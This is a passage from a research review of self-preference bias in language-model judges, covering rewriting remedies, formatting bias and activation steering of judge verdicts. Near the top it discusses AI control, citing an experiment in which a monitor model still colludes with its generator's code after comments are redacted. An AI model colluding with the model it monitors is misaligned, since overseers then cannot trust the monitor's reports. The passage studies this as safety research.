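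This is stronger evidence than the MBPP+ restyling test gave that removing surface features from both candidates can reduce favouritism, but it does not show that recognition caused the favouritism. If Claude Haiku rates a particular style of comment more highly than other judges do, and writes its own comments in that style, removing the comments would eliminate its answers' advantage even if it had never recognised them as its own. Most of the evidence on self-preference also comes from one model.

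Normalisation also left authorship cues that the judges did not use, since a classifier trained on the programs could still attribute most normalised pairs correctly, well above chance. This matters in AI control, which studies how to use AI models safely even if they may act against their developers' wishes. One proposal is to have a copy of a model monitor the original's code after redaction, which removes comments and formatting that might carry hidden signals between them. Synonym replacement is a mild form of redaction. Barkhordar and Thapa cite an experiment by Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) in which a monitor trained to recognise its generator's code could still collude with it after the researchers had removed the comments. Redaction that prevents an ordinary judge from recognising authorship may therefore fail against one that has learned to use other cues.

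## Rewriting whole answers in a common style

Replacing two words leaves most of an answer's style intact, so a judge may still recognize who wrote it. Researchers have tried to remove this cue by having a language model rewrite whole answers in a common style. But a full rewrite can also change what an answer claims and how appealing it is, so if the verdict changes, it is harder to tell why.

There are several ways to make two answers read alike. In the lighthouse example, suppose Model A again compares its own wrong answer (option 2) with Model B's correct one (option 3).

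- In neutral rewriting, a third model rewrites both answers in a style that belongs to neither author.
- In judge paraphrasing, Model A rewrites Model B's answer in its own words and leaves its own answer alone, so that both read like Model A.
- In style transfer, a rewriter puts Model A's answer into Model B's style, or the reverse. If it does both, the style of each answer points to the wrong author.

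### Judge paraphrasing

After synonym replacement had reduced harmful self-preference, Mahbub and Feng asked each judge to paraphrase the competitor's answer without changing its meaning. They used the same five judges and the same reading-comprehension questions. They expected recognition and harmful self-preference to fall further, since both answers would now look like the judge's work.

Instead, the judges picked out their own answers more often than before and became less accurate on the harmful cases, in which only the competitor's answer is right. Mahbub and Feng conclude that judges recognise and prefer their own answers on more than one level. Once the differences in style are gone, a judge chooses the answer whose claims it agrees with. They call this shared belief. Model A still takes option 2 to be right, so it prefers the answer that defends option 2, however the other answer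 is worded.

If Mahbub and Feng are right, no rewrite that preserves meaning can eliminate self-preference, because the judge would have to ignore its own view of what is correct. They suggest the more modest goal of stopping judges from relying too heavily on what they already believe.

### Swapping the reasons

Mahbub and Feng tested whether style or belief influences a judge more. They had the competitor write a reason for the judge's option, and the judge write one for the competitor's option. Model A, as the judge, would then see its own answer, option 2, with a reason in Model B's style, and Model B's answer, option 3, with a reason in Model A's style. If Model A switched to option 3, the familiar style would have outweighed its belief.

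The three stronger judges, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, moved towards the competitor's correct option when they had written the reason for it themselves. The two weaker judges, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, became less accurate because the competitor's reasons reinforced their preference for their own wrong options. Mahbub and Feng infer that stronger models are better at recognising themselves and prefer their own writing even when it contradicts their earlier choice.

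The quality of the reasons could produce the same pattern. A strong judge probably writes better reasons than most of its competitors, especially when it defends the correct option and the competitor defends a wrong one. A weak judge often faces a stronger competitor that may make even a wrong option sound convincing. Each judge would then just be choosing the better argument. To check this, one could show the swapped answers to judges that wrote neither. If their verdicts shifted in the same direction by the same amount, self-recognition would not be needed to explain the result.

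### Why self-preference rose

The judge may simply have solved the question again. Mahbub and Feng's prompt gave it the whole passage and asked which answer was correct, not which was better written or argued. If Model A misread the story both times, it would also have favoured another model's defence of option 2. The proxy baseline could test this by replacing Model A's answer with such a defence and repeating the comparison with the paraphrased competitor. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* used proxies on these questions, but its published results cover only the original answers.

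Once the judge has paraphrased both answers, the wording of both is its own, so the question of which one it wrote no longer has a clear answer. Style can hardly explain why it then picks its original answer more often. The judge is probably picking the answer it agrees with, as it may also have done before the paraphrasing.

Evidence from other tasks fits this reading. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, by Laurito and colleagues, five models chose between a human's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film. Models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, given each author's popularity and each judge's general liking for model-written text, and this difference could be due to chance. In the other, by Tan and colleagues, models answered questions using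 two passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. The extra preference for a model's own passages was 0.148 on that experiment's scale, and models favoured passages by others in their family almost as much as their own. Żatuchin points out that a passage a model writes to answer a question repeats what it already believes, so the experiment cannot separate a preference for its own text from a preference for text it agrees with. The comparison between the two experiments is only suggestive, because they used different measures and mostly different models, none released after 2024.

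Agreement explains why self-preference would survive a change of style, but not why it would rise, since Model A already agreed with option 2 before the paraphrasing. If Model A had favoured Answer 1 because of both its style and its own belief, making the styles equal should have weakened the preference. For the preference to grow, the paraphrase must have made Answer 2 less attractive. Perhaps Model B's original wording had been persuasive, or Model A wrote a weak version of an argument it considered wrong.

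This second possibility would also fit the result with synonyms, because in both experiments the judge chose the edited answer less often. Synonym replacement edited the judge's own answer, while judge paraphrasing edited the competitor's. Mahbub and Feng's checks with human readers and other judges make damage an unlikely explanation for the synonym result, but they report no such checks for judge paraphrasing, which alters far more of the text.

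The result fits poorly with the idea that judges favour their own text because it is more predictable to them. Model A should be able to predict its own paraphrase of Answer 2 more easily than Model B's wording, so paraphrasing should have helped Answer 2. However, Mahbub and Feng did not measure predictability, and a claim that Model A judges to be wrong may be hard for it to predict in any wording.

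### Neutral rewriting by a third model

Neutral rewriting avoids some of these problems, because the rewriter edits both answers and puts neither in the judge's words. If self-preference falls after rewriting, style was probably part of the cause; otherwise, the judge is more likely responding to the content. The rewriter should not come from the judge's model family, because its style might be familiar to the judge.

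*Beyond the Surface* tested this on its 500 AlpacaEval requests by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the answers of both models in a pair in an "attractive" or a "humorous" style. The researchers therefore removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel of gold judges. The table shows the DBG scores, in percentage points, for two pairs of judges. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the other model in its pair. The two Llama models are base models.

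| Judge | Style after rewriting | DBG score before | DBG score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |

All four scores fell, but only slightly for the larger models. With 500 questions, the fall from 2.0 to 1.2 is a net change of four answers. The choice of gold judges had a larger effect. With DeepSeek-V3 on the panel, the same two Llama models scored 0.4 and 21.6 before any rewriting, so removing one gold judge moved each score by 2.9 points.

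Adding the two scores in a pair removes this problem. Suppose the gold judges prefer the larger model's answers on a share *g* of questions, while the larger model prefers them on a share *p* and the smaller model on a share *q*. The larger model's DBG score is *p* − *g*. The smaller model's is *g* − *q*, because its answers win whenever the larger model's lose. The sum is *p* − *q*, which does not depend on the gold judges. For the Llama pair, the sum was 22.0 with either panel and fell to 8.6 after rewriting. For the Qwen pair, it fell from 10.4 to 7.1. Rewriting therefore brought the two judges' verdicts closer together, especially for the Llama models.

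It is less clear whether the win rates came closer because each judge favoured itself less. DeepSeek-V3 writes much better than a base model with 8 billion parameters, and may have improved the smaller model's answers as it restyled them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the larger judge always picks the better answer and the smaller one guesses. If the larger model writes the better answer 70% of the time, the two judges' win rates differ by 20 points. If the rewriter improves the smaller model's answers so that the larger model's are better only 58% of the time, the difference falls to 8 points, even though neither judge has changed how it judges.

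To check that rewriting preserved meaning, *Beyond the Surface* compares text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that reflect a text's meaning, for answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct before and after rewriting. When plotted in two dimensions, the two sets of points overlap heavily. This shows that the rewritten answers covered much the same topics as the originals, but not that each answer kept its claims, since a missing "not" or a corrected number would hardly change such a plot. The paper notes that some self-preference remained and suggests that content may be responsible, but it does not report whether the judges still recognised their own answers.

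### Favouritism without recognition

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested neutral rewriting on a related bias, in which a judge favours models trained on its own outputs. They trained each copy of a small base model on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. These three models then judged the "student" models against each other. For each judge in a pair, the researchers calculated the percentage by which its win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. The bias score is the mean of the two percentages.

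In one experiment, Qwen3-8B rewrote the students' answers to remove distinctive style, formatting or wording while keeping the meaning. By then, Gemini 2.0 had replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge.

| Pair of judges | No rewriting | Style removed | Formatting removed | Wording removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Gemini | 17.5% | 9.0% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| GPT and Llama | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| Llama and Gemini | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.5% | 18.2% |

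Rewriting reduced the bias in the two pairs where it was large. Changing the wording helped least, and hardly at all with Llama and Gemini, so replacing words may leave cues in style and layout.

When the original three judges saw two answers and had to pick their own student's, they were right 30% to 52% of the time, which is no better than chance. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain signs of their origin. The judges apparently responded to some of these signs without being able to identify the source. A preference for a familiar style is therefore a more likely explanation than explicit recognition. The result doesn't settle the question for ordinary self-preference, though, because a judge may recognise its own answers more easily than a student's.

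In a separate test, paraphrasing did not help. Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers that people had judged. One answer in each pair came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs, such as Vicuna. They measured how much more often the judge wrongly chose that model's answer than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points without a remedy and 18.7 with paraphrasing. Adjusting the judge's scores afterwards, using a separate set of examples to estimate its bias, reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

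The two experiments may disagree because they used different models and forms of rewriting, but also because they used different measures. The score in the table does not compare verdicts with correct answers, so it falls whenever two judges become more alike, even if both are wrong. The test with human verdicts counts errors, and rewriting did not reduce them.

### Changes in content

A rewriter can change an answer's claims even when told to preserve them. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase single sentences that reported scientific findings. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then compared how certain each original and its paraphrase sounded. Depending on the model, paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64.0% of the sentences. For sentences from radiology reports, the range was 24.3% to 38.3%. In rewriting tasks, most of the models raised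 the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One radiology report mentioned lung disease as a possible explanation for an empty space behind the breastbone, and Qwen3-8B's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause.

Human readers often disagreed about how certain a sentence sounded, so these percentages are rough, though GPT-5.4 mini matched the average human rating better than a typical single reader did. Prompts that asked the models to preserve certainty reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Whole answers contain many such sentences, so a rewriter has more chances to change something that affects the verdict.

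Rewriting can also change length and detail. In simulated consultations between doctors and patients, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that doubling the length of the doctor model's replies was associated with ranking 1.66 to 3.00 places higher out of eight, depending on how much of the consultation the judge saw. The longer replies may have been better, so this does not prove that length swayed the judges. But a rewriter that condenses long answers more than short ones could reorder a ranking without changing how much any judge favours its own answers. The paper also suggests that judges may prefer the kinds of evidence that their own answers tend to include. A faithful rewrite would keep that evidence, so the preference would remain.

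Researchers can hold the chosen option fixed when rewriting multiple-choice answers, and they can rerun the tests on rewritten programs. Open-ended answers have no equivalent safeguard. If a rewriter corrects an error in one, its old quality label is wrong, so someone has to judge the rewritten answers again before calling a verdict harmful.

### Preferences for style in general

Judges also prefer some styles regardless of who wrote the text. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured this by showing five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a notation for headings, bold text and bullet points. The style bias is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred markdown minus the share in which it preferred prose, so a judge that called every pair a tie would score 0.

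| Judge | Style bias towards markdown | Bias towards longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

The last column comes from pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. To check whether markdown was just easier to read, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the style pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges with the strongest bias preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Two readers give only a rough estimate of human preference, but the gap is large for most of the judges.

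*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a more harmful form of this bias, in which a judge prefers attractive formatting even when the content is wrong. In its example, a plain answer correctly states that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, while an answer with a bold heading states that 0.11 is greater.

If a judge prefers markdown and also writes in it, putting both candidates in the same format removes the advantage its own answer would get. This makes the verdict fairer but, like removing comments from code, it cannot show that recognition caused the favouritism. Rewriting only one candidate, as in judge paraphrasing, can introduce a difference in formatting.

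### One changed verdict, three possible reasons

Suppose Model A first chooses its own Answer 1 in the lighthouse example. A third model then rewrites both answers, and Model A switches to Answer 2, which is correct.

The rewrite may have hidden who wrote Answer 1. The original answer contained the sentence "Her restlessness in the opening scene underscores this", which Model A had used as evidence that it wrote the answer. That sentence is now "She seems restless in the opening scene", and Model A no longer identifies the answer as its own or favours it.

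The rewrite may instead have made Answer 1 less appealing. Suppose Answer 1 had a bold heading and two bullet points, Answer 2 was a plain sentence, and Model A tends to choose answers with headings and bullet points, whoever wrote them. Rewriting both answers as plain sentences would remove Answer 1's advantage, even though authorship never affected Model A's choice.

Or the rewrite may have changed the argument. Suppose Model B wrote that the letter "may" reveal a debt, since the keeper goes to the bank that morning. The rewriter drops the "may" and presents the bank visit as proof. Model A now rates Answer 2 as more convincing, but it is judging a stronger claim than Model B made.

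To narrow these down, a researcher could show the original and rewritten pairs to Model D, which wrote neither answer. If Model D also moves towards Answer 2, the likely reason is a change in content or a widely shared taste in formatting. The researcher can separate those two by restoring only the "may" in one test and only the original format in another.

If rewriting changes only Model A's votes, it may have removed a sign of authorship, or it may have removed a style that Model A prefers and Model D does not. These explanations are hard to separate because a model tends to write in the style it prefers. One could look for answers that other models happened to write in Model A's style and that Model A does not identify as its own. If those answers lose as many of Model A's votes when rewritten as Model A's own answers do, a preference for the style is enough to explain the change.

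## Steering the judge's internal activations

Rewriting an answer to hide its author may also change its quality. Steering avoids this problem by leaving both answers unchanged and altering the judge's activations while it reads them. It could also test the self-recognition hypothesis more directly. Researchers could remove the part of Model A's activations that represents "I wrote this", if they can find it, and see whether Model A still prefers Answer 1. So far, they have done the two halves of this test separately. One group found a direction that controls whether a model claims to have written a text, but did not ask the model which text was better. Another found directions that change a judge's verdicts, but did not check whether they were related to authorship.

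### How a steering vector works

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the judge in the main steering experiment, represents each token it reads as a list of 4,096 numbers. Each of the model's 32 layers in turn computes something from the list and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. In a judging prompt, the two tokens that matter may be "1" and "2".

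One can think of the list as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, in which some directions correspond to properties of the text or of the model's response. Earlier research found such directions for truthfulness and refusal, according to Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. A steering vector points in one of these directions, and researchers add a multiple of it at a chosen layer:

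h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list, v is the steering vector and α is the strength of the push. If three of the numbers in h are 2, 1 and 0, the matching numbers in v are −1, 0 and 1, and α is 0.5, then the new numbers are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. A negative α pushes the other way. Researchers can also remove a direction, called projecting it out, by measuring how far h extends along v and subtracting that much. The size of this change differs from text to text.

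The usual way to find v is to compare two groups of cases:

v = mean of h over desired cases − mean of h over undesired cases

For a judge, the desired cases might be fair verdicts and the undesired ones biased verdicts. Features the two groups share, such as a news article followed by two summaries, cancel out, leaving a vector that contains every average difference between the groups, including any the researcher wasn't looking for. If the judge answered "1" more often in the biased cases, the vector would also push it towards "2".

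Researchers can instead search for a vector that produces the answers they want. They keep the model's weights fixed and adjust v step by step to reduce a loss:

loss = −log P(desired answer) − log(1 − P(undesired answer))

The model computes both probabilities with v added to its activations. If it gives the desired answer a probability of 0.2 and the undesired one 0.8, the loss is about 3.2. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is about 0.2. This method can work with fewer examples, but it can yield any vector that produces the desired answers, regardless of what that vector represents.

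### A direction for claiming authorship

Ackerman and Panickssery looked for an authorship direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After they trimmed all texts to the same length, the model could hardly distinguish its own writing from other models', so they derived the direction by comparing its texts with human ones. Even then, when shown one text at a time, the model gave its own text a higher probability of "yes, I wrote this" than the human text in only 52% to 66% of pairs, depending on the dataset. The researchers therefore selected cases in which it seemed able to identify its own writing.

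1. They collected 734 pairs of texts for which the model had confidently claimed its own text and denied the human one.
2. They asked about each text again, with "A" and "B" standing for answers such as "Me" and "Someone else". The model was right about 68% of the time. They kept the 290 pairs for which it was right about both texts.
3. They recorded the activations at the last ten tokens of each prompt, at every layer, and subtracted the average for human texts from the average for the model's own.
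4. They removed the part of the result that merely reflected the form of the answer, such as a tendency to reply "A" or "yes" or to use the word "I".

Adding the vector at layers 14 to 16 could make the model claim it had written every text, and subtracting it could make the model deny writing any. When the researchers asked who had written a news report about election lawsuits, the model named a journalist. With the vector added, it replied, "I think that I wrote this!" Projecting the vector out at layer 16 reduced claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, regardless of who had written the text. This projection didn't affect answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions, so the model seems to rely on this direction specifically for authorship.

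The test most relevant to judging is what Ackerman and Panickssery call colouring. They added the vector to the tokens of a text as the model read it, but not to the token at which the model answered. This made the model more likely to say it had written the text. When the model saw two texts, colouring one could change which one it said it had written.

Hiding true authorship this way worked much less well. When the researchers projected the vector out of the texts, the model became less confident of the correct answer in 53% to 58% of trials, compared with about 50% expected if the change had no effect. A remedy for self-preference needs to hide true signs of authorship more than it needs to add false ones.

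The vector may also represent something broader than authorship. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, and those at the other extreme were unpleasant or technical. This contrast could reflect the difference between a chatbot and a human writer, which would do little to distinguish Llama's answer from GPT-3.5's.

G. found that a different vector, which represents how uncertain Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is about the next token, also controls the model's claims of authorship. Without steering, the model gave an average probability of 0.85 that it had written its own summaries and 0.16 that it had written summaries written by people. Steering the model towards low uncertainty raised both averages to about 0.99, and steering it towards high uncertainty lowered both to about 0.05.

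Most of this effect came from the tokens before the summary. When G. steered only those, the model's probability of claiming human summaries rose from 0.16 to 0.71. Steering only the summary's own tokens never made the model claim human text, and strong steering in either direction made it deny writing its own. Colouring, by contrast, worked on the text itself, although the two studies used models of very different sizes. No direction that G. measured correlated above about 0.6 with the model's claims, and G. concluded that recognition has several causes. Removing one direction might therefore leave a judge with other ways to recognise its answer.

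Both studies also tested explicit claims of authorship, which may depend on different processes than a judge's implicit response to its own text.

### From authorship to verdicts

*Breaking the Mirror* followed a hackathon project, *Manipulating Self-Preference in LLMs*, in which four of the same researchers first tried to steer verdicts. Nguyen, Barzdukas and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compare its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's, and it preferred its own 77.5% of the time. Using 155 pairs of cases, they averaged the difference in activations between cases where it chose its own summary and cases where it chose GPT-3.5's.

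Making the judge more biased was easier than making it less so. Adding the vector at layer 12 switched about 85% of the verdicts for GPT-3.5 to Llama, while subtracting it reversed only about 26% of the verdicts for Llama. Subtracting the vector at layers 14, 15 and 16 had almost no effect. The project also had no good standard of quality. Its conclusion that the two models wrote equally good summaries was based on their scores on a test of general knowledge.

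In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas and colleagues used the same judge and competitor but added gold judges. The judge and competitor each wrote one-sentence summaries of 1,000 articles from XSum, a collection of BBC news stories. The gold judges, Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then voted on which summary of each article was better. The researchers discarded Llama's verdicts that changed with the order of the summaries and sorted the rest into harmful self-preference, legitimate self-preference and unbiased agreement.

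The judge received pairs of summaries with or without authorship labels. Without labels, the summaries were numbered and the judge replied "1" or "2". With labels, the prompt marked one summary as the judge's own and the other as another model's, and the judge replied "Mine" or "Other". The labelled prompt also told the judge to consider its own writing preferences, which seems to encourage the bias being studied. The steered examples in the appendix use a more neutral version of the prompt, so it is unclear which version produced the results.

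The researchers computed the contrastive vector by subtracting the average activations for biased verdicts from those for unbiased ones. They trained the optimised vector on the harmful cases in which Llama had been most confident of its own summary, adjusting the vector for 20 steps to make Llama choose GPT-3.5's summary. Steering worked best around layer 14, close to the layers that had worked for claims of authorship.

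They compared the vectors with two other remedies, a warning in the prompt and direct preference optimisation (DPO). For DPO, they trained a small set of added weights on all three kinds of verdict, with the gold judges' choice as the preferred answer. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed. A good remedy would have a high figure in the first column and low figures in the other two.

| Method | Harmful self-preference | Legitimate self-preference | Unbiased agreement |
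|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive vector, no labels | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Optimised vector, no labels | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Contrastive vector, labels | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Optimised vector, labels | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| DPO | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Warning prompt | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the harmful verdicts, about twice as many as DPO did. But they also changed many correct verdicts, a problem Barzdukas and colleagues call "countervailing instability".

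### What it costs to reverse 97% of harmful verdicts

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 200 are harmful self-preference, 400 legitimate self-preference and 400 unbiased agreement. It is right 800 times. With the contrastive vector and no labels, 97% of the harmful verdicts change, so 194 become correct. But 348 of the legitimate verdicts and 92 of the agreements also change, so 440 correct verdicts become wrong and the judge is right only 554 times.

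| Method | Verdicts repaired | Verdicts spoiled | Correct verdicts out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| DPO | 98 | 76 | 822 |
| Optimised vector, no labels | 194 | 388 | 606 |
| Always choose the other summary | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Contrastive vector, no labels | 194 | 440 | 554 |
| Contrastive vector, labels | 194 | 452 | 542 |

On these numbers, DPO improves the judge slightly, but both contrastive vectors do worse than always picking the competitor's summary. These results depend on how common harmful verdicts are. If the correct verdicts divide evenly between the two kinds, DPO helps once harmful verdicts exceed about 16% of the total, while the unlabelled contrastive vector helps only above about 36%.

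Averages can also be misleading about the optimised vector. In the example, the judge's summary is better 400 times, but the judge chooses it 600 times. After steering, the judge chooses its own summary 418 times. Of these verdicts, 6 are harmful, 212 are legitimate, and 200 are cases where it had previously chosen the other summary correctly. On a measure that compares only overall rates, such as the DBG score, the bias would appear to have almost disappeared, although the judge now makes 194 more mistakes. Barzdukas and colleagues present a similar result as a success, in which steering moves the judge's average probability of choosing itself close to the gold judges' rate.

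The comparison with DPO also needs some caution because the paper describes no separate test set. The researchers may have tested the trained judge on examples it had seen in training, and the vectors on examples they had used to compute them.

### Were the harmful verdicts wrong?

The researchers checked the gold judges against human readers, who agreed with 80.2% of the decisions they reviewed. The rate was 90.5% for unbiased agreement and 84.7% for legitimate self-preference, but only 43.8% for harmful self-preference. If the readers had to pick one of the two summaries, then they sided with Llama in more than half of the cases the study counts as bias.

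One example shows how similar the summaries could be. Both describe a judge-led inquiry into cost overruns on Edinburgh's tram project. Llama's summary names the first minister who announced the inquiry, and GPT-3.5's mentions that the trams had begun running. Steering made Llama switch its choice from its own summary to GPT-3.5's. The gold judges would count this as a correction, but some readers might disagree.

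If the human readers are right, only about 88 of the 200 harmful verdicts in the example would be wrong. Reversing 97% of the 200 would then correct about 85 wrong verdicts and overturn about 109 right ones. This estimate is rough because the researchers checked only 283 decisions in total, but it means a high reversal rate is not clearly a benefit even within the harmful cases.

Some of the remaining errors may also be unrelated to authorship. Barzdukas and colleagues did not use a proxy baseline like the one in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, so they can't rule out that Llama would have preferred an equally weak summary by another model just as often.

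### Warning the judge

In the warning prompt, Llama was told that evaluators tend to prefer their own outputs and was asked to be aware of this bias, but to choose its own response if that was objectively better. Barzdukas and colleagues report that the prompt corrected none of the harmful verdicts.

The rest of the warning prompt's row in the table is hard to believe. If the figures are shares of verdicts that changed, the warning made Llama switch from its own summary every time that choice was correct, but never when it was wrong. It also reversed 88% of Llama's correct choices of the other summary. More plausibly, the last two figures in the row are shares of verdicts that stayed the same. The warning would then have changed 12% of the correct choices of the other summary and no other verdicts. The paper defines stability as the share of correct verdicts that a method preserves, so the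 two measures would be easy to mix up, but neither its text nor its appendix makes clear which one the row reports.

The optimised vector with labels may have the same problem. According to the printed figures, it corrected 23% of the harmful verdicts and spoiled about 80% of the correct ones. If that 80% is instead the share that stayed the same, the vector changed about a fifth of the verdicts of every kind, which would make more sense for weak steering. This doubt doesn't apply to the contrastive vectors, because the text describes their high rate of change for legitimate self-preference and low rate for agreement.

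In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on newer and mostly much larger judges: Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. The tests covered seven other biases, such as preferences for longer answers and for answers with fabricated citations. The warnings sometimes helped a great deal, as when Gemma's accuracy on answers with fabricated citations rose from 51.0% to 74.8%. But across the 21 combinations of judge and bias, scores rose in 13 and fell in seven. A second method, in which the judge criticised its first verdict and then reconsidered, raised scores in 20 of the 21.

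These results do not show that a warning would reduce self-preference. Yin and colleagues mention self-preference only in a control experiment, in which they told Claude that the verdict it was criticising was either its own or another model's. This changed its final accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. Claude was reviewing a verdict, so the result is weak evidence of how it would judge an answer it had written.

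The tests with citations, confident wording and formatting may also have made warnings look safer than they are. Yin and colleagues always attached the attractive feature to the wrong answer, so too much suspicion of citations could only improve a judge's accuracy. A judge warned about self-preference has a harder task, because its own answer is often the better one.

### What the vector may have learned

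Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that harmful self-preference may lie along one direction in the activations, while correct verdicts depend on other directions or on patterns that no single direction can capture. There is a simpler explanation for much of the damage. Llama chose its own summary in every harmful verdict. If it chose GPT-3.5's summary in most of the unbiased verdicts used for the contrast, the vector would mainly represent the difference between choosing its own summary and choosing the other. Adding the vector would then push Llama towards the other summary regardless of quality.

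Such a push cannot separate good verdicts from bad ones. Let z be the strength of the judge's preference for its own summary, so that it chooses that summary whenever z is above zero. If steering subtracts the same amount, c, from z each time, the verdict changes whenever z is between 0 and c. Harmful and legitimate verdicts will then change at similar rates unless the judge's preference was already weaker when it was wrong. The contrastive vectors fit this pattern, since they changed 97% of the harmful verdicts and 87% to 93% of the legitimate ones.

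On this account, though, steering should never switch the judge's choice from the other summary to its own, and the contrastive vectors did so in 20% to 23% of the agreements. They must have had some other effect as well, possibly pushing the judge towards a particular position, such as "1". Barzdukas and colleagues name order effects as a major confounding factor, even though they discarded inconsistent verdicts.

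The optimised vector without labels changed about half of both kinds of correct verdict. A judge that answered at random, or always named the same position, would do the same, but it would reverse only about half of the harmful verdicts. The vector reversed far more of those, perhaps partly because the researchers had optimised it on some of them.

### Testing a recognition direction on verdicts

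None of these vectors tests the self-recognition hypothesis, because the researchers computed them from biased and unbiased verdicts rather than from recognised and unrecognised text. No published experiment appears to have applied an authorship vector to verdicts about quality, although Nguyen and colleagues had planned to study how recognition and preference are related.

The test could use existing methods. In the lighthouse example, a researcher could use colouring to make Model B's answer seem to Model A like its own, then ask Model A which answer is correct. If a belief about authorship causes the favouritism, Model A should choose Model B's answer more often. Projecting the authorship vector out of both answers should reduce harmful self-preference while leaving most legitimate verdicts unchanged.

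A positive result would need two checks. The vector found by Ackerman and Panickssery responds to cheerful, helpful writing, so colouring an answer with it might make the answer seem better as well as more familiar. Researchers could test this by computing a similar vector for a third model's text and seeing whether colouring an answer with that vector also raises its score. They would also have to confirm that the authorship vector distinguishes one model's answers from another's, since it was built to separate a model's writing from human writing.

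### Controls from a later study

*Inside the Unfair Judge*, from July 2026, includes several controls that *Breaking the Mirror* lacks, though it does not study self-preference. Xu and colleagues gave judges single answers to score from 1 to 10, then added features that should not affect the score, such as a label naming a supposed author. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, writing "GPT-4:" before answers hardly changed their average score, but "GPT-2:" lowered it by 0.38 points.

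To find a steering vector for each bias, they compared the activations for an answer with and without the added feature, using cases where the score changed by at least two points. They then tested the vectors for three kinds of feature that lower scores. Adding the vector to the activations for an ordinary answer lowered its score much as the feature itself had, and subtracting it when the answer had the feature brought the score back close to its original level. Random vectors of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. This control was needed because a strong push in any direction might change many of a judge's verdicts.

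Xu and colleagues also tried steering with a vector for a different bias. Its effect was less than half that of the matching vector, but about three to four times that of a random one. Biases therefore seem to share some directions, and a vector meant for one may alter others. Each bias also spanned about three to five directions in Llama-3.1-8B. If the same is true of self-preference, steering with a single vector would leave some of it in place.

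Xu and colleagues used steering to find out what causes biased scores, and do not propose it as a remedy. They also trained a simple detector, which may be more practical, to predict from the activations whether one of the added features would lower the judge's score. On three benchmarks it had not seen, the detector had an AUC of 0.82, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen affected case above a randomly chosen unaffected one 82% of the time. A language model that read only the text had an AUC of 0.63. A similar detector for self-preference could flag suspect verdicts for a person to check, so that a remedy would not have to change every verdict.

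### One small judge and one competitor

The evidence on steering self-preference comes from one judge with 8 billion parameters, one competitor and one kind of text. Barzdukas and colleagues also found that Llama overrated its own solutions to programming problems, but they did not report steering on that task.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may not be a typical case of self-preference. When Yang and colleagues had it compare equally good answers to general requests, it consistently chose its own in 2.0% of pairs, against a baseline of 8.0%, so it slightly disfavoured its own answers. That baseline also means that, on pairs written by other models, it gave the same verdict when the order of the answers was swapped only about 16% of the time. If it was similarly sensitive to order on news summaries, discarding the inconsistent verdicts would have left Barzdukas and colleagues with a small and unusual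 sample.

Larger judges might respond better to steering. The clearest excess self-preference so far is in models such as Qwen2.5-72B, whose weights are openly available, so researchers could try steering a judge with a better-established bias. They would still have to choose a layer and a strength for each model. Even in the same Llama model, subtracting a vector at layer 14 did almost nothing in the hackathon project, while steering at that layer in *Breaking the Mirror* reversed nearly all the harmful verdicts. The two studies computed and scaled their vectors differently, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

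Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which commercial providers do not normally give their customers. Xu and colleagues measured biased scores in seven judges, including GPT-4.1, but analysed the activations of only three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Anthropic could steer the Claude judges it uses in its own audits, but a company that uses Claude as a judge through the API would have to change the prompt or the answers being judged instead.

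## Training judges not to favour themselves or their model family

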